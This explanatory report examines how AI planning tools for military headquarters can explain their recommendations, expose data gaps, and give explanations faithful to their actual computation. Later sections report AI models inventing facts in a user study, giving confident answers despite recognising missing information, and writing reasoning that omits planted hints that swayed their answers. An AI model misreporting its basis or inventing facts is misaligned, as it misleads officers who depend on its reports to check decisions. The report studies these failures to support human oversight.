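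In the researchers' example, two rovers must collect a rock sample, a soil sample and a photograph. The original plan takes 53 units of time and uses Rover 0 for the rock. A user asks why Rover 1 did not do that job. The researchers remove the option of using Rover 0, run the planner again and get a plan that takes 63 units.

That answers the question, but in the new plan Rover 1 does everything, which looks odd. When the researchers require the planner to use Rover 0 for something, it adds a pointless drive and the total stays at 63. When they require Rover 0 to achieve one of the goals without sampling the rock, the planner finds no plan, because Rover 0 cannot reach the soil site and only Rover 1 has a suitable camera. The first answer, "ten units longer", was correct, but it took these further questions to show why.

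Krarup and colleagues turned this method into a working tool. The user picks one of seven question types, such as "why is this action not used?", and fills in the details. The tool converts the question into an extra constraint, runs the original planner again and shows the two plans side by side, with colours marking the actions that are new, moved or gone. In one warehouse example, the user asks why Tom prepares a shelf so long before Jerry delivers the pallet. The tool delays the shelf preparation by at least eight minutes, and the delivery finishes 7.5 minutes later because Tom is now in Jerry's way.

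The officer might ask why the blocking force has to leave for the bridge at 14:00 instead of 16:00. The software could set the departure to 16:00 and run its simulation again. If the enemy then reaches the bridge first in seven of 20 simulated outcomes, compared with four for the earlier departure, the officer can see how waiting two hours would affect the mission and weigh that against any benefit of waiting.

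The method can give misleading answers. Fox and colleagues point out that a planner may include the forced step and then undo it. For example, a planner told to hold the force in reserve might do so for one minute and then send it to the bridge as before. Many practical planners also do not guarantee the best plan, because the search would take too long, so if the officer's alternative scores badly, the idea may be poor or the software may have found a poor way of carrying it out. Sometimes the forced alternative may score better than the original recommendation. The officer should count this as a success for the explanation, since it exposed a weakness in the plan.

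### Correcting the officer's picture

An officer may also prefer a different plan because of a mistaken belief about the situation. Comparing scores will not resolve that disagreement, because the officer would calculate different scores. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat explanation as finding which beliefs to change.

Their method starts with two models of the situation, the system's model S and the human's model H. Each contains the starting facts, the goals, and what every action requires, does and costs. Write C(π, M) for the cost of plan π in model M, and C*(M) for the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The recommended plan π* needs explaining when it is the best plan in the system's model but not in the human's:

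C(π*, S) = C*(S), but C(π*, H) > C*(H)

A *complete* explanation is a set of changes to H, all consistent with S, that produces an updated model H′ in which the recommended plan is the best one:

C(π*, H′) = C*(H′)

The *minimally complete* explanation is the shortest of these. It minimises

|Γ(H′) Δ Γ(H)|

where Γ turns a model into a list of separate statements, and Δ picks out the statements that appear on only one of the two lists.

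In the paper's example, a robot must tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves, or it may fall over. A person who does not know this will think the tucking is a wasted step. The shortest explanation is a single statement that moving requires a tucked arm.

For the bridge, "cost" can be the chance that a plan fails. Suppose the officer believes the reserve can quickly drive to the bridge, so that Plan B would succeed 85% of the time if the enemy came. Plan B would then have an 82% chance of success overall, which beats Plan A's 71%. The system holds three facts that the officer lacks. The reserve's road is cut, the blocking force's mortars are broken, and a neighbouring artillery battery has orders to cover for them. The ranking depends on which of these the officer hears about:

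| Facts added to the officer's picture | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 82% |
| Road cut | 71% | 43.5% |
| Road cut, mortars broken | 39.5% | 43.5% |
| Road cut, mortars broken, battery covering | 71% | 43.5% |

The minimally complete explanation, "the reserve's road is cut", is true and enough to make Plan A come out best. But if the officer later hears about the mortars from someone else, Plan B will look better again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a stricter kind of explanation, called *monotonic*, which no remaining difference between the models can overturn. The shortest one here would mention the road and the battery.

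Even the monotonic explanation leaves out the broken mortars, which make Plan A depend on someone else's artillery battery. If that battery received other orders, Plan A would drop behind Plan B. The method selects facts because they help the recommended plan come out best, so it can leave out a weakness that doesn't change the ranking. This is much better suited to a robot reassuring a bystander than to an officer who is supposed to look for faults.

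The method also assumes that the system's model is correct. If the officer's picture differs because of a radio report that has not reached the system, the system will try to correct the officer. Chakraborti and colleagues do allow the person to respond by asking for a change to the system's model. A headquarters needs that option, and a display could support it by listing the important differences in both directions and letting officers mark whether their own picture or the system's model is out of date.

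Finding the differences is difficult in practice. The paper assumes that the software already has the human's model in a usable form and that the human can plan as well as the software. A headquarters could approximate the model by recording which reports the officer has opened, but the officer may not believe them. There may also be several equally short explanations. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey of the field, cites evidence that users value some explanations more than others even when they are equivalent in theory.

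### Many plans in many futures

Planners often test each plan only against what they think the enemy is most likely to do. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), a design for the South Korean military, describes the analysis step this way. At the bridge, the enemy is most likely to come, so the comparison would be 80% for Plan A against 30% for Plan B. The officer would not see that Plan B is the better plan in three cases out of ten.

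*Option awareness* means understanding how good the available options are compared with one another, as distinct from knowing the facts of the situation. In their research on it, Drury and colleagues simulate each option many times, varying what the decision-maker cannot control, such as the size of a fire or the traffic. They then draw a box plot for each option, which shows the middle result, the spread around it and the extremes.

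Their example compares sending zero to five fire trucks to rescue people stranded on a second-floor awning. Sending one truck has the lowest middle, worst-case and best-case costs. The researchers call such an option *robust* because it gives acceptable results over the widest range of plausible futures. The option with the best expected score may not be robust, since it can do badly when conditions differ from those assumed.

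Seeing which option is most robust is the first of three levels of option awareness. The second is understanding which conditions produce good and bad results, and the third is using that understanding to improve an option. To support the second level, Drury and colleagues used software to search thousands of simulated outcomes for simple rules. In one set of fire scenarios, sending two trucks or fewer always led to a bad result. For a small fire, sending more than three trucks from Station B always led to a good result if they arrived in under seven minutes. A dispatcher who knows that rule can check the traffic before choosing a station.

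Drury and colleagues report that in their earlier experiments such displays made decisions better, faster and more confident. Medical Xpress' *Emergency response could be faster, better, and more confident with 'option awareness'* (2013) reports the same pattern from a later paper by Mark Pfaff and others in the group. The results are encouraging, but the studies concern emergency response, and in an emergency such as a fire no enemy is trying to deceive the decision-maker. Greater confidence is also welcome only if the simulated futures include the one that happens, because a box plot built on a wrong assumption about the enemy would make an officer more confident for no good reason.

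*The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* (Kase, Hung and colleagues, 2022), from the US Army's research laboratory, proposes that interfaces show a short list of the best and nearly best strategies as a decision tree, with the risks and rewards of the main choices. Including the nearly best strategies is useful because a one-point difference between two plans is usually smaller than the error in the estimates. The officer can then choose between them on grounds the software did not score, such as which unit is more tired.

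### Computed reasons and written ones

All the methods above rely on a model that software can change and run again, which a search-based planner has. If the officer asks what would happen without the artillery battery, the software can remove the battery from the model, run it again and report the new result. Its explanation is a calculation that someone else could repeat.

A language model can generate a reason for recommending one plan over another without running a calculation, so nobody can check the reason by redoing one. Repeating the request with one fact changed is also a weaker test for a language model than for an automated planner, because a language model may write a different plan the second time even if nothing has changed.

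Goecks reproduces the instructions for COA-GPT, the US Army's experimental language-model planner. The model must begin each plan with an overview explaining why the plan is feasible, suitable and an acceptable balance of cost and risk, followed by the orders to individual units. Because a language model produces text in sequence, it writes that the risk is acceptable before it writes the orders that create the risk.

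A simulation provides computed evidence, but in the workflow Goecks describes, it runs after the commander has approved the final plan. The commander therefore can't see results that might justify rejecting the plan before approving it. Running the simulation first would be easy because the plans take only seconds to generate, and it would let the commander compare their results before choosing.

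The test results also show that plans with similar total scores can differ in their losses. Goecks generated five plans with each version of COA-GPT and simulated each plan ten times. The best version, after human feedback, scored 3.4% below a human expert. But COA-GPT's plans lost more friendly units than the other methods did, while the expert lost the fewest and destroyed the most enemy units. The scoring rule gives equal weight to losing a friendly unit and destroying an enemy one, so a commander who cared more about friendly losses would have seen a much larger gap.

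Part of that gap comes from the set-up. The expert could redirect units throughout the battle, whereas COA-GPT gave each unit one order at the start. The "human feedback" consisted of two fixed instructions, the first of which sent both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The test therefore shows that the program can follow a correction, but not whether a commander reading its reasons would notice that one was needed.

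### What designers have tested with users

*Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a language-model planning assistant by a team from Britain, Canada and Germany. Ten employees of the simulation company CAE, none with military experience, had to protect a sensitive site from intruders, attacks and accidents. The assistant suggested which unit to send next, and users could ask for its reasoning, a detailed plan or an answer to their own question. Each person worked with and without it, in an easy session with five threats and a hard one with 14.

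In the hard session, participants investigated 83.6% of the 14 threats without the assistant and 67.1% with it, a drop of about two threats. They resolved about 42% without it and 41% with it. Eye tracking showed that they spent around a fifth of their time looking at the assistant's text and correspondingly less watching the map, which may explain these results.

The participants rarely asked for explanations, averaging about one question of their own per session besides answering a few yes-or-no prompts. The researchers note that the task may have been too simple to need more, and the participants were novices using an unpolished interface and models that are now old. Still, the finding is awkward for contrastive explanation, which depends on users asking. When users are under time pressure, the software should probably show the most important comparison without waiting for a question.

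Some of the assistant's answers also included made-up facts. When a user asked whether more armed units were available, it said yes, although its instructions listed only one. It also placed the site's main entrance on the north side, where there was water. A search-based planner can send only units on its list, though the list itself may be wrong. Designers could get much of the same protection by having ordinary code check the language model's suggestions against the list before anyone sees them.

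Designs published in 2026 are considerably more ambitious. Park and colleagues want the software to compare plans on their chance of success, expected damage and reliability. It should also justify each predicted outcome and show at which phase of the operation a plan gains or loses its advantage. Identifying the phase would be useful because an officer may be able to fix one weak phase without abandoning the plan. Park and colleagues call explainable AI essential, but they say only that the system considers the plans' strengths and weaknesses "comprehensively", without specifying how much extra damage would outweigh a given gain in the chance of success.

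*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a Brazilian design in which language-model agents query databases and sensors and propose options. Each recommendation must come with a justification traceable to its sources, and a human must approve anything that would affect operations or weapons. The officer at the bridge could use those sources to check whether the software had taken account of the strike on the fuel trucks. The sources would not show the weights, however, so a plan with a source for every fact could still depend on an unstated judgement of how much a casualty matters.

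The Brazilian proposal is conceptual, but it includes measures for testing a prototype, such as the share of recommendations with a complete chain of evidence, how often humans override the system and how long approval takes. The override rate will be hard to interpret alone, since a low rate could mean that the plans are good or that nobody is checking them. A better test would be to plant known faults in some of the plans and count how many the officers catch.

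### The plan that is not on the list

A correct comparison between Plan A and Plan B can still lead to a poor choice if it leaves out a better plan. Suppose there is a Plan C, which sends a small party to the bridge at once and keeps the rest of the force in reserve. It succeeds 75% of the time if the enemy comes and 70% if not. At a 70% chance of arrival, it succeeds 73.5% of the time overall, slightly more often than Plan A. More importantly, it is the best of the three plans whenever the chance of arrival is between 10% and 80%. The switching point at one in three was a sound guide to choosing between A and B, but with Plan C available, the officer should not consider only those two.

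AI can generate every possible course of action only when there are very few options. Park and colleagues write that current AI can do so given good data on routes and forces. But if a battalion has 12 platoons, and each could go to any of six places at any of four times, there are about 37 million billion combinations. A computer checking a million per second would need more than a thousand years to check them all. Real planners discard most of the possibilities without examining them, and may discard a good plan in the process.

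A limited set of orders can also exclude a plan. COA-GPT's instructions require it to order every friendly unit either to advance to a point while attacking anything on the way or to engage a particular enemy unit. There is no order for holding a unit in reserve. In the bridge example, the program would have no direct way to express Plan B, so its explanation of why it chose to attack would compare one attack with another.

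Krarup and colleagues' tool answers contrastive questions by adding constraints to the existing model, so every alternative it produces is a plan the original model already allowed. An officer can use it to find a good plan that the search missed, but not one that needs an action the programmers never included.

Human staffs miss options too. Drury and colleagues cite research showing that experienced people under time pressure tend to take the first option that seems satisfactory, and software that offers ten plans may well include one a tired staff would have missed. The display can reduce the remaining risk of missing an option by stating which kinds of action the software considered, for example "attack and block only; no reserve, delay or withdrawal". It can also let the officer enter a new plan for the same simulation to score. At the bridge, an officer who sketched Plan C would see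 it beside the other two, with at least a 70% chance of success whether or not the enemy came.

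## Showing what the system does not know

Even a full list of plans can mislead an officer if the scores depend on stale or missing information. Preece and Cerutti (2019), in *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations*, use a military definition of situational understanding that covers threats, opportunities and "gaps in information". They also expect wartime data to be noisy and incomplete.

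### Six kinds of gap

Software can detect several kinds of data gap, but each needs a different check and a different display.

| Kind of gap | At the bridge | How software could detect it | What the screen could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never collected | Nobody has looked at a forest track that leads to the bridge | Compare the ground the plan depends on with the ground that sensors covered | "Forest track: not observed" |
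| Out of date | The newest image of the road is 30 hours old | Compare each item's age with how fast its subject changes | "Image 30 hours old; drive to bridge takes 3" |
| Contradictory | A patrol puts the battalion on the road, an intercepted message puts it in barracks | Compare all reports about the same unit | Both reports, with a forecast for each |
| In another database | An ally has a six-hour-old image | Search a shared catalogue of other headquarters' holdings | "Newer image exists", with a button to request it |
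| Filtered out | The software dropped a villager's report because of a low reliability score | Log every item that a filter removes | "1 report excluded", with a link to it |
| Outside training | The vehicles carry netting that appears in none of the training pictures | Measure how closely the new picture resembles the old ones | "Unfamiliar image: label unreliable" |

The officer needs to know what kind of gap the system has because the remedies differ. A drone could photograph the forest track, but the flight would be unnecessary if an ally already had the picture. More images of the same netting will not help a classifier that cannot recognise it, but a human analyst might identify the vehicles quickly.

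Filters can remove a lot of evidence without any indication on the screen. For example, a classifier might mark an object as a vehicle on the map only if it scores above 0.5. If ten objects each score 0.45, and the scores are well calibrated, four or five of them are probably vehicles, but the map shows none.

### Confident numbers with little behind them

A forecast can give a low probability and still be well supported by data. If a fresh image shows the battalion in barracks, and battalions in that state reached their target within 12 hours in ten of 200 past cases, then 5% is a well-supported forecast. If nobody has looked at the barracks for a week, the software might still return 90%. A screen that warned the officer only about low percentages would flag the 5% forecast but give no warning that the 90% forecast relied on old information.

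Software can produce numbers that look certain from incomplete information because it often fills gaps automatically. Many search-based planners use the closed-world assumption, under which any fact missing from the starting list counts as false. If nobody has reported mines on the road, the planner treats the road as free of mines. Other programs substitute a typical value. If an artillery battery has not reported its ammunition, the program might use the average for that type of battery, and the plan's score then looks the same as if the battery had counted its shells that morning. The display should mark such values as assumed.

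### Dates, sources and assumptions

An **age stamp** shows when a person or sensor gathered a piece of information. It has to give the time of the observation, not the time someone loaded the file, since a database can put yesterday's date on a five-year-old record. The reader also has to compare the information's age with how quickly the situation can change. A 30-hour-old picture is good evidence about the bridge, which does not move. But a battalion 60 kilometres away, driving at 20 kilometres an hour, could arrive in three hours, a tenth of the picture's age.

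A **source trail** links each statement on the screen to the reports behind it, which helps officers see when several reports repeat the same evidence. For example, there might be an even chance that the battalion has left its barracks before three reports of movement arrive, each three times as likely to appear if it has left as if it has not. Three independent reports would raise the odds that it has left to 27 to 1, or 96%, but three reports of the same drone sighting would raise them only to 3 to 1, or 75%. An officer who is shown 96% can discount it after seeing that the reports share a source.

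A **list of assumptions** shows what the plan takes for granted, such as "road open, last confirmed 11:00". The list can never be complete for a system that uses machine learning. The ICRC explains that such a system may derive assumptions from data instead of following ones that programmers wrote, and that these become harder to show to the user as the system becomes more complex. Software can still list the assumptions that planners entered and the gaps in the data that it filled.

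The Brazilian planning assistant that Braga and colleagues propose would point out gaps in sensor coverage and periods when a capability is unavailable. It would also list its assumptions, but the proposal mentions this only for feasibility studies, which compare things like cost, schedule and suppliers' offers. Such a list would be at least as useful alongside a battle plan.

### Blank areas and unfamiliar pictures

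A blank area on a map could mean that a drone searched it and found nothing, or that no drone went there. The usual remedy is to mark unsearched ground separately, such as with grey hatching. However, the evidence behind "searched, nothing found" also varies widely.

Imagine a 50% chance that the battalion is hiding in a wood. If a drone would spot it there 80% of the time and sees nothing, the chance falls to

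(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

In heavy snow, the drone might spot a battalion in the wood only 30% of the time. If it found nothing, the chance that the battalion was there would still be about 41%, not far below the 50% for a wood that nobody has searched. A careful map would therefore shade ground by how good the search was. The shading should also fade back to "no data" over time, because the battalion could enter the wood after the drone has left.

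Unfamiliar pictures are harder to flag, because an ordinary classifier scores them like any others. One remedy, which Preece and Cerutti name among the foundations of their own work, is evidential deep learning. The network returns an amount of evidence for each label, and a shortage of evidence counts as uncertainty:

uncertainty = K / (K + E)

The uncertainty is K/(K + E), where K is the number of possible labels and E is the total evidence for all of them. With four labels and 36 units of evidence, the uncertainty is 4/40, or 10%. With no evidence it is 100%, and the screen can show "unfamiliar object" instead of a label. The method works only if training has taught the network to produce little evidence for any label when a picture is unfamiliar. It is also little help against a good decoy, which is designed to look familiar.

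### When reports disagree

Software can easily hide a contradiction between two reports by showing only an average. If the patrol is right, the battalion has an 85% chance of reaching the bridge, but if the intercepted message is right, the chance is 20%. A program that gives the patrol a 77% chance of being right will display the weighted average, 70%.

The officer would do better with "85% if the patrol is right, 20% if the message is right". These figures fall on either side of the one-in-three switching point, so the choice of plan depends on which report is correct. An officer who knows the patrol leader may judge that better than the software.

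A range of "20–85%" would be less helpful here, since it suggests that the probability could be anywhere in between. Ranges suit unknown quantities that vary smoothly, such as the battalion's speed. The software can run its simulation at the lowest and highest plausible speeds and show both results, for example "62–76%, depending on road speed".

### Gaps that no system can report

Software can detect that something is missing only if it has a description of what should be there. With a list of batteries and a reporting schedule, it can flag a battery that missed its daily report. If it has a template of an enemy battalion with three companies, and sensors have found two, it can report that the third has not been found. But if the enemy has brought up a second battalion, and no sensor, report or template indicates its presence, the software cannot list that battalion as missing.

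Successful deception leaves no visible gap either, because false evidence fills it. The ICRC warns in its observations that attacks on machine-learning systems often produce errors that operators cannot detect. In *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*, Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) suggest making some staff "human deception checkers", who would help validate incoming data. They could notice that a column of tanks has left no tracks, but they too can miss a good deception.

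A display can at least show how often unlisted problems have caused past forecasts to fail. If six of the last 40 forecasts failed for reasons that were missing from their lists of gaps, the officer knows that a short list does not mean there is little to worry about. Somebody has to investigate each failed forecast to produce that figure.

### Whether language models admit ignorance

When a language model writes the summary, an officer may learn of a gap only if the model reports it. Models differ greatly in how readily they report that they lack an answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test that the firm Artificial Analysis uses to measure this, with 6,000 factual-recall questions on 42 topics. The test's "hallucination rate" is the proportion of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, including refusals and partial answers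 (current definition from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*).

In November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A few weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had put Claude Opus 5.5 at 50% and Gemini 4 Argon at 4%. The rate also varies with the effort setting. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 11% at high effort but 4% at medium. A model does not have to be powerful to have a low rate, as LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, scored 8%.

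This rate alone is not enough to choose a model by. Gemini 4 Argon answered about 48% of the questions correctly and only about 2% wrongly. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% correctly and, judging by its overall score, about 12% wrongly. Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and how easily the staff can catch it. The rate also counts every wrong answer as a guess, though a model may have learned some of them from mistaken sources.

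Models guess partly because of how developers grade them. Most tests reward right answers and don't penalise wrong ones, so a model scores best by answering every question (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

A model can be good at recalling facts but poor at noticing that a report is missing from a file. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested whether models decline questions they cannot properly answer. Results ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions to near zero on another. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that a model may recognise in its reasoning that a question lacks essential information and still give a definite answer. In a headquarters, a warning that information is missing would then appear in the model's working but not in the summary.

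Telling a model to decline when it lacks evidence helps some models more than others. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a test in which three older models received 100 questions without any supporting evidence, so the right response was always to decline. By default, none of them did. When told to decline without evidence, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did so every time, but GPT-3.5 did so only 62 times. A separate gate that blocked unsupported answers brought the number of refusals to between 98 and 100 for all three. Since every question called for a refusal, the test does not show how often the gate would block a good answer.

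Missing information also leads to worse decisions in military planning tests. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945 and removed between 20% and 80% of the tactical details. The models' performance fell severely. Human planners would also do worse with most of the facts missing, so it matters more to an officer whether the models point out what they lack. The benchmark's main score covers targets, resources, timing and the protection of friendly forces, so it does not measure this directly.

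### How people treat gaps and warnings

People easily overlook what a display leaves out. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start, with branches for causes such as the battery and the fuel system and a last branch for "all other problems". Some people saw a version without several of the main branches. The share of failures they assigned to "all other problems" should have risen about sixfold to account for the missing branches, but it only roughly doubled. Car mechanics were also insensitive to the omissions.

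People may not allow for missing information even when they know it is missing. In 1996 Lyle Brenner, Derek Koehler and Amos Tversky asked people to predict how juries would decide legal disputes. Participants who read only one side's arguments were more confident than those who read both, but generally less accurate. Asking them to judge how strong the other side's case might be reduced the bias but did not remove it. A label such as "data incomplete" may therefore have little effect. It is probably better to show what the missing report could contain and what would follow from it, as in the two forecasts for the patrol and the intercepted message.

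Adding a warning for every gap creates another problem, because people stop responding to warnings they see too often. In a 2017 study of primary care clinicians whose software displayed reminders about patients, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional one they received during a visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. Some of the ignored reminders were probably unnecessary, so the clinicians may have been right to skip them, but a person in the habit of skipping warnings can also miss an important one.

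None of these experiments involved officers approving plans, but a planning system could easily produce as many warnings as medical software does. If 20 plans a day each carry 15 warnings about missing data, and only one warning per plan could change the decision, the officer will see 300 warnings a day, 280 of which make no difference.

### Which gaps to show first

The most useful way to rank gaps is by whether filling them could change the decision. The expected benefit of filling a gap, which decision theorists call the **value of information**, is the expected success of the best plan chosen after seeing the information minus the expected success of the best plan now.

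For the bridge, a new image has a 20% chance of showing the battalion still far away, which would lower the estimated chance of arrival from 70% to 25%. Otherwise the estimate would rise to 81.25%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible estimates average to 70%, as they should, because the officer cannot expect the image to raise or lower the estimate on average.

| After the image | Chance of this result | Plan A | Plan B | Best plan |
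|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival estimate falls to 25% | 20% | 57.5% | 63.75% | Plan B |
| Arrival estimate rises to 81.25% | 80% | 74.375% | 38.4375% | Plan A |

If the officer waits for the image and then chooses the better plan, the expected success is

0.20 × 63.75% + 0.80 × 74.375% = 72.25%

Without the image, Plan A succeeds 71% of the time. The image raises the overall chance of success by 1.25 percentage points, entirely because the officer would switch to Plan B in one case in five.

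A report can reveal a great deal about the enemy without helping the officer make this decision. Suppose an intercepted message were equally likely to raise the estimated probability of the battalion's arrival to 100% or lower it to 40%. The message would improve the forecast more than the image would, cutting the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.12, compared with 0.16 for the image. But Plan A is better at both 40% and 100%, so the officer would choose it in either case.

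This is a reason to be cautious about choosing observations by how much uncertainty they remove. Madison and colleagues suggest that software could identify the observations that would most reduce uncertainty about what others will do. In this example, such software would request the message before the image.

The ranking of the gaps also depends on what the commander wants, so the commander's weights have to go into the calculation first. With the earlier deduction of three points per expected casualty, for example, the switching point is 52%. A result of 40% would then favour Plan B by seven points, and the message would be worth 3.5 points.

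Language models currently seem poor at picking out the information a decision needs. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested them on mission analysis. The models read invented but realistic files of ten to twelve documents, which were deliberately incomplete and partly contradictory, and wrote a brief for the commander. Planning experts supplied 1,257 requirements for grading the briefs.

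Across 16 language models, the briefs met 72% of the requirements about limits on the operation but only 31% of those about what the commander still needed to know. That was the lowest figure for any part of the task. About six failures in ten were omissions, which are hard for a reader to spot because they don't make any sentence in the brief wrong. The benchmark includes no briefs by human staffs, and a tired staff might also do badly. But where the software has a model it can rerun, it can calculate which gaps matter instead of relying on a language model to mention them.

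The calculation needs an estimate of what the missing information might show, and for some gaps nobody has one. The screen should mark these gaps "effect unknown" rather than put them at the bottom of the list. Filling two gaps can also change the plan when filling either one alone would not, so the software should test some combinations.

The officer then has to judge whether the information would raise the chance of success by more than waiting for it would lower it. Perfect knowledge of whether the battalion was coming would raise expected success to 78.5%, so no report on that question could add more than 7.5 points. The image would add 1.25 points, which justifies very little delay. That gain would be lost if waiting reduced Plan A's chance against an arriving enemy from 80% to 78%. In the earlier simulation, a two-hour delay let the enemy reach the bridge first in three more outcomes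 out of 20, so waiting that long would probably lower the chance of success by far more than the image would raise it.

The officer might avoid the delay by sending the force at 14:00 and having a drone photograph the road while the force is driving. If the photograph arrives while the force can still turn back, the officer gets most of the benefit. To plan this, the officer needs to see on the screen when the photograph will arrive and the latest time at which the force can turn back.

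## Whether the explanation matches how the system reached its answer

Suppose the display in the bridge example gives "Fuel trucks seen moving east" as a reason for its 70%. The report is genuine, and the reason is sensible because the bridge lies to the east and a battalion needs fuel to advance. An engineer then removes the report from the system's data and runs the forecast again, and the result is still 70%.

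If the report had affected the forecast, the figure should have fallen without it. Suppose such a sighting is three times as likely when the battalion is coming as when it is not. A probability of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, so without the sighting the odds would be 7 to 9, a probability of about 44%. The reason on the screen is true and relevant, but it seems to have had no effect on the forecast.

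### Faithful and plausible explanations

A *faithful* explanation reports what actually produced the output, while a *plausible* one convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two and that doing so is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the program's real reasoning. In that case, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

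Faithfulness is also different from correctness. If a planning system ranked Plan A first because someone typed a weapon's range as 50 kilometres instead of 5, a faithful explanation would show the 50-kilometre figure, and an officer who knew the weapon would reject the plan at once. An explanation that instead cited good fields of fire would hide the error.

Officers cannot detect an unfaithful explanation just by reading it closely. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the system well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Nor is an explanation necessarily faithful because it helps users make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary program that highlights words in a text as its reasons, choosing random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights would improve users' decisions, although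 they have nothing to do with how the program reaches its answers.

### What each method guarantees

Explanations taken directly from the planning software's calculation are the most certain to match how it reached its answer. If it ranks Plan A first because 71% is more than 43.5%, and displays those two figures, the explanation is part of the calculation. Jacovi and Goldberg still advise verifying any claim that a system is "inherently interpretable".

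The guarantee also does not cover what other software does with the figures. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a language model turning these figures into prose may leave out causes or invent them. Designers can instead use the language model at the start, to translate a question into code that an ordinary program then runs. Young (2026) describes this approach in *Lie to Me* as faithful by construction but unsuited to open-ended problems. The model can also mistranslate the question, for example by writing 16 kilometres instead of 60. The code would then show exactly how the software reached its answer, but the answer would be wrong.

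Feature-attribution methods estimate how much each input contributed to an output, and engineers apply them afterwards to systems that nobody can read directly. One method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records the system's output for each, and fits a simple formula to predict those outputs. Another, SHAP, adds the inputs in different orders and averages how much each one changes the output. Neither method guarantees that the explanation matches how the system reached its answer, though engineers can measure how well a fitted formula reproduces the system's behaviour on similar cases.

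Even an exact attribution is easy to misread. Suppose a second patrol also saw the fuel trucks, and the forecast is 70% with either report or both, but 44% with neither. The first report added to the calculation raises the forecast by 26 points and the second adds nothing, so each gets a SHAP value of 13 points when averaged over both orders. An officer who reads "+13 points" might expect the forecast to drop to 57% if one patrol was mistaken, but it would stay at 70%.

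**Language models** can write their reasons before or after the answer. When the reasons come afterwards, the model generates text to fit an answer it has already given. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the model has no access to the process that produced the answer, so nothing guarantees that the reasons are faithful to that process.

Reasoning written before the answer (a *chain of thought*) is more likely to have affected it than an explanation written afterwards. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that a model can do only a limited amount of computation in one step, so for harder problems it writes down intermediate results and uses them in later steps. The answer to a problem too hard for a single step must therefore depend partly on what the model wrote down, but a model can solve an easy problem directly, and its written reasoning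 may then have had no effect on the answer.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer by inserting errors into the reasoning and checking whether the rest of the text reflects them. It concludes that the extent to which the reasoning determines the answer depends on the difficulty of the task. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from question to answer, one through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it. A model can use both at once, so the written reasoning an officer reads may contain only some of the reasons for the answer.

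Engineers can also examine a network's **activations**, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. These are direct evidence of the computation, but people or other software must interpret them, and the interpretation may be wrong.

### Removing or changing the evidence

Researchers don't have a model's true reasons to check an explanation against, as *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) notes, so they mostly test how the output responds when the input changes. The engineer's test at the bridge is one example, called *erasure*. Researchers can also alter the evidence, for example by changing "moving east" to "moving west".

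Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this kind of test. In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code that picks a random number, giving the range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11 in 26 of 30 attempts. The names of the code's two inputs, "max" and "min", led to the mistake. When the researchers' software renamed them "a" and "b", which doesn't change how the code runs, the mistake appeared in only one of 30 attempts.

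The repetition is necessary because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that even removing a comma can change an answer. If a model's forecasts for the bridge typically vary by five points from run to run, 30 runs with the truck report and 30 without would be enough to detect an effect of about three points. With only one run of each, an analyst could easily miss that effect or see one that isn't there.

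An unchanged forecast can also have more than one explanation. If two patrols reported the same trucks, removing one report has no effect even though the trucks matter, so the engineer should remove both. If the forecast stays at 70%, the engineer should then remove every report. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which models kept giving answers after researchers had deleted the information needed to answer. A model that returns 70% for an empty file is probably relying on what it learned in training, whatever reports it cites.

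Results for one system are weak evidence about another. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the dataset. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks and kinds of input, because one counterexample is enough to show that almost any method sometimes fails. A headquarters could rerun 200 past forecasts of ground movements, each without the report its explanation cited, and count how many changed.

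### Planting a hint

Researchers can also add something to a question that should not affect the answer, then check whether the model mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues added biasing cues to their questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their written reasoning did not mention it.

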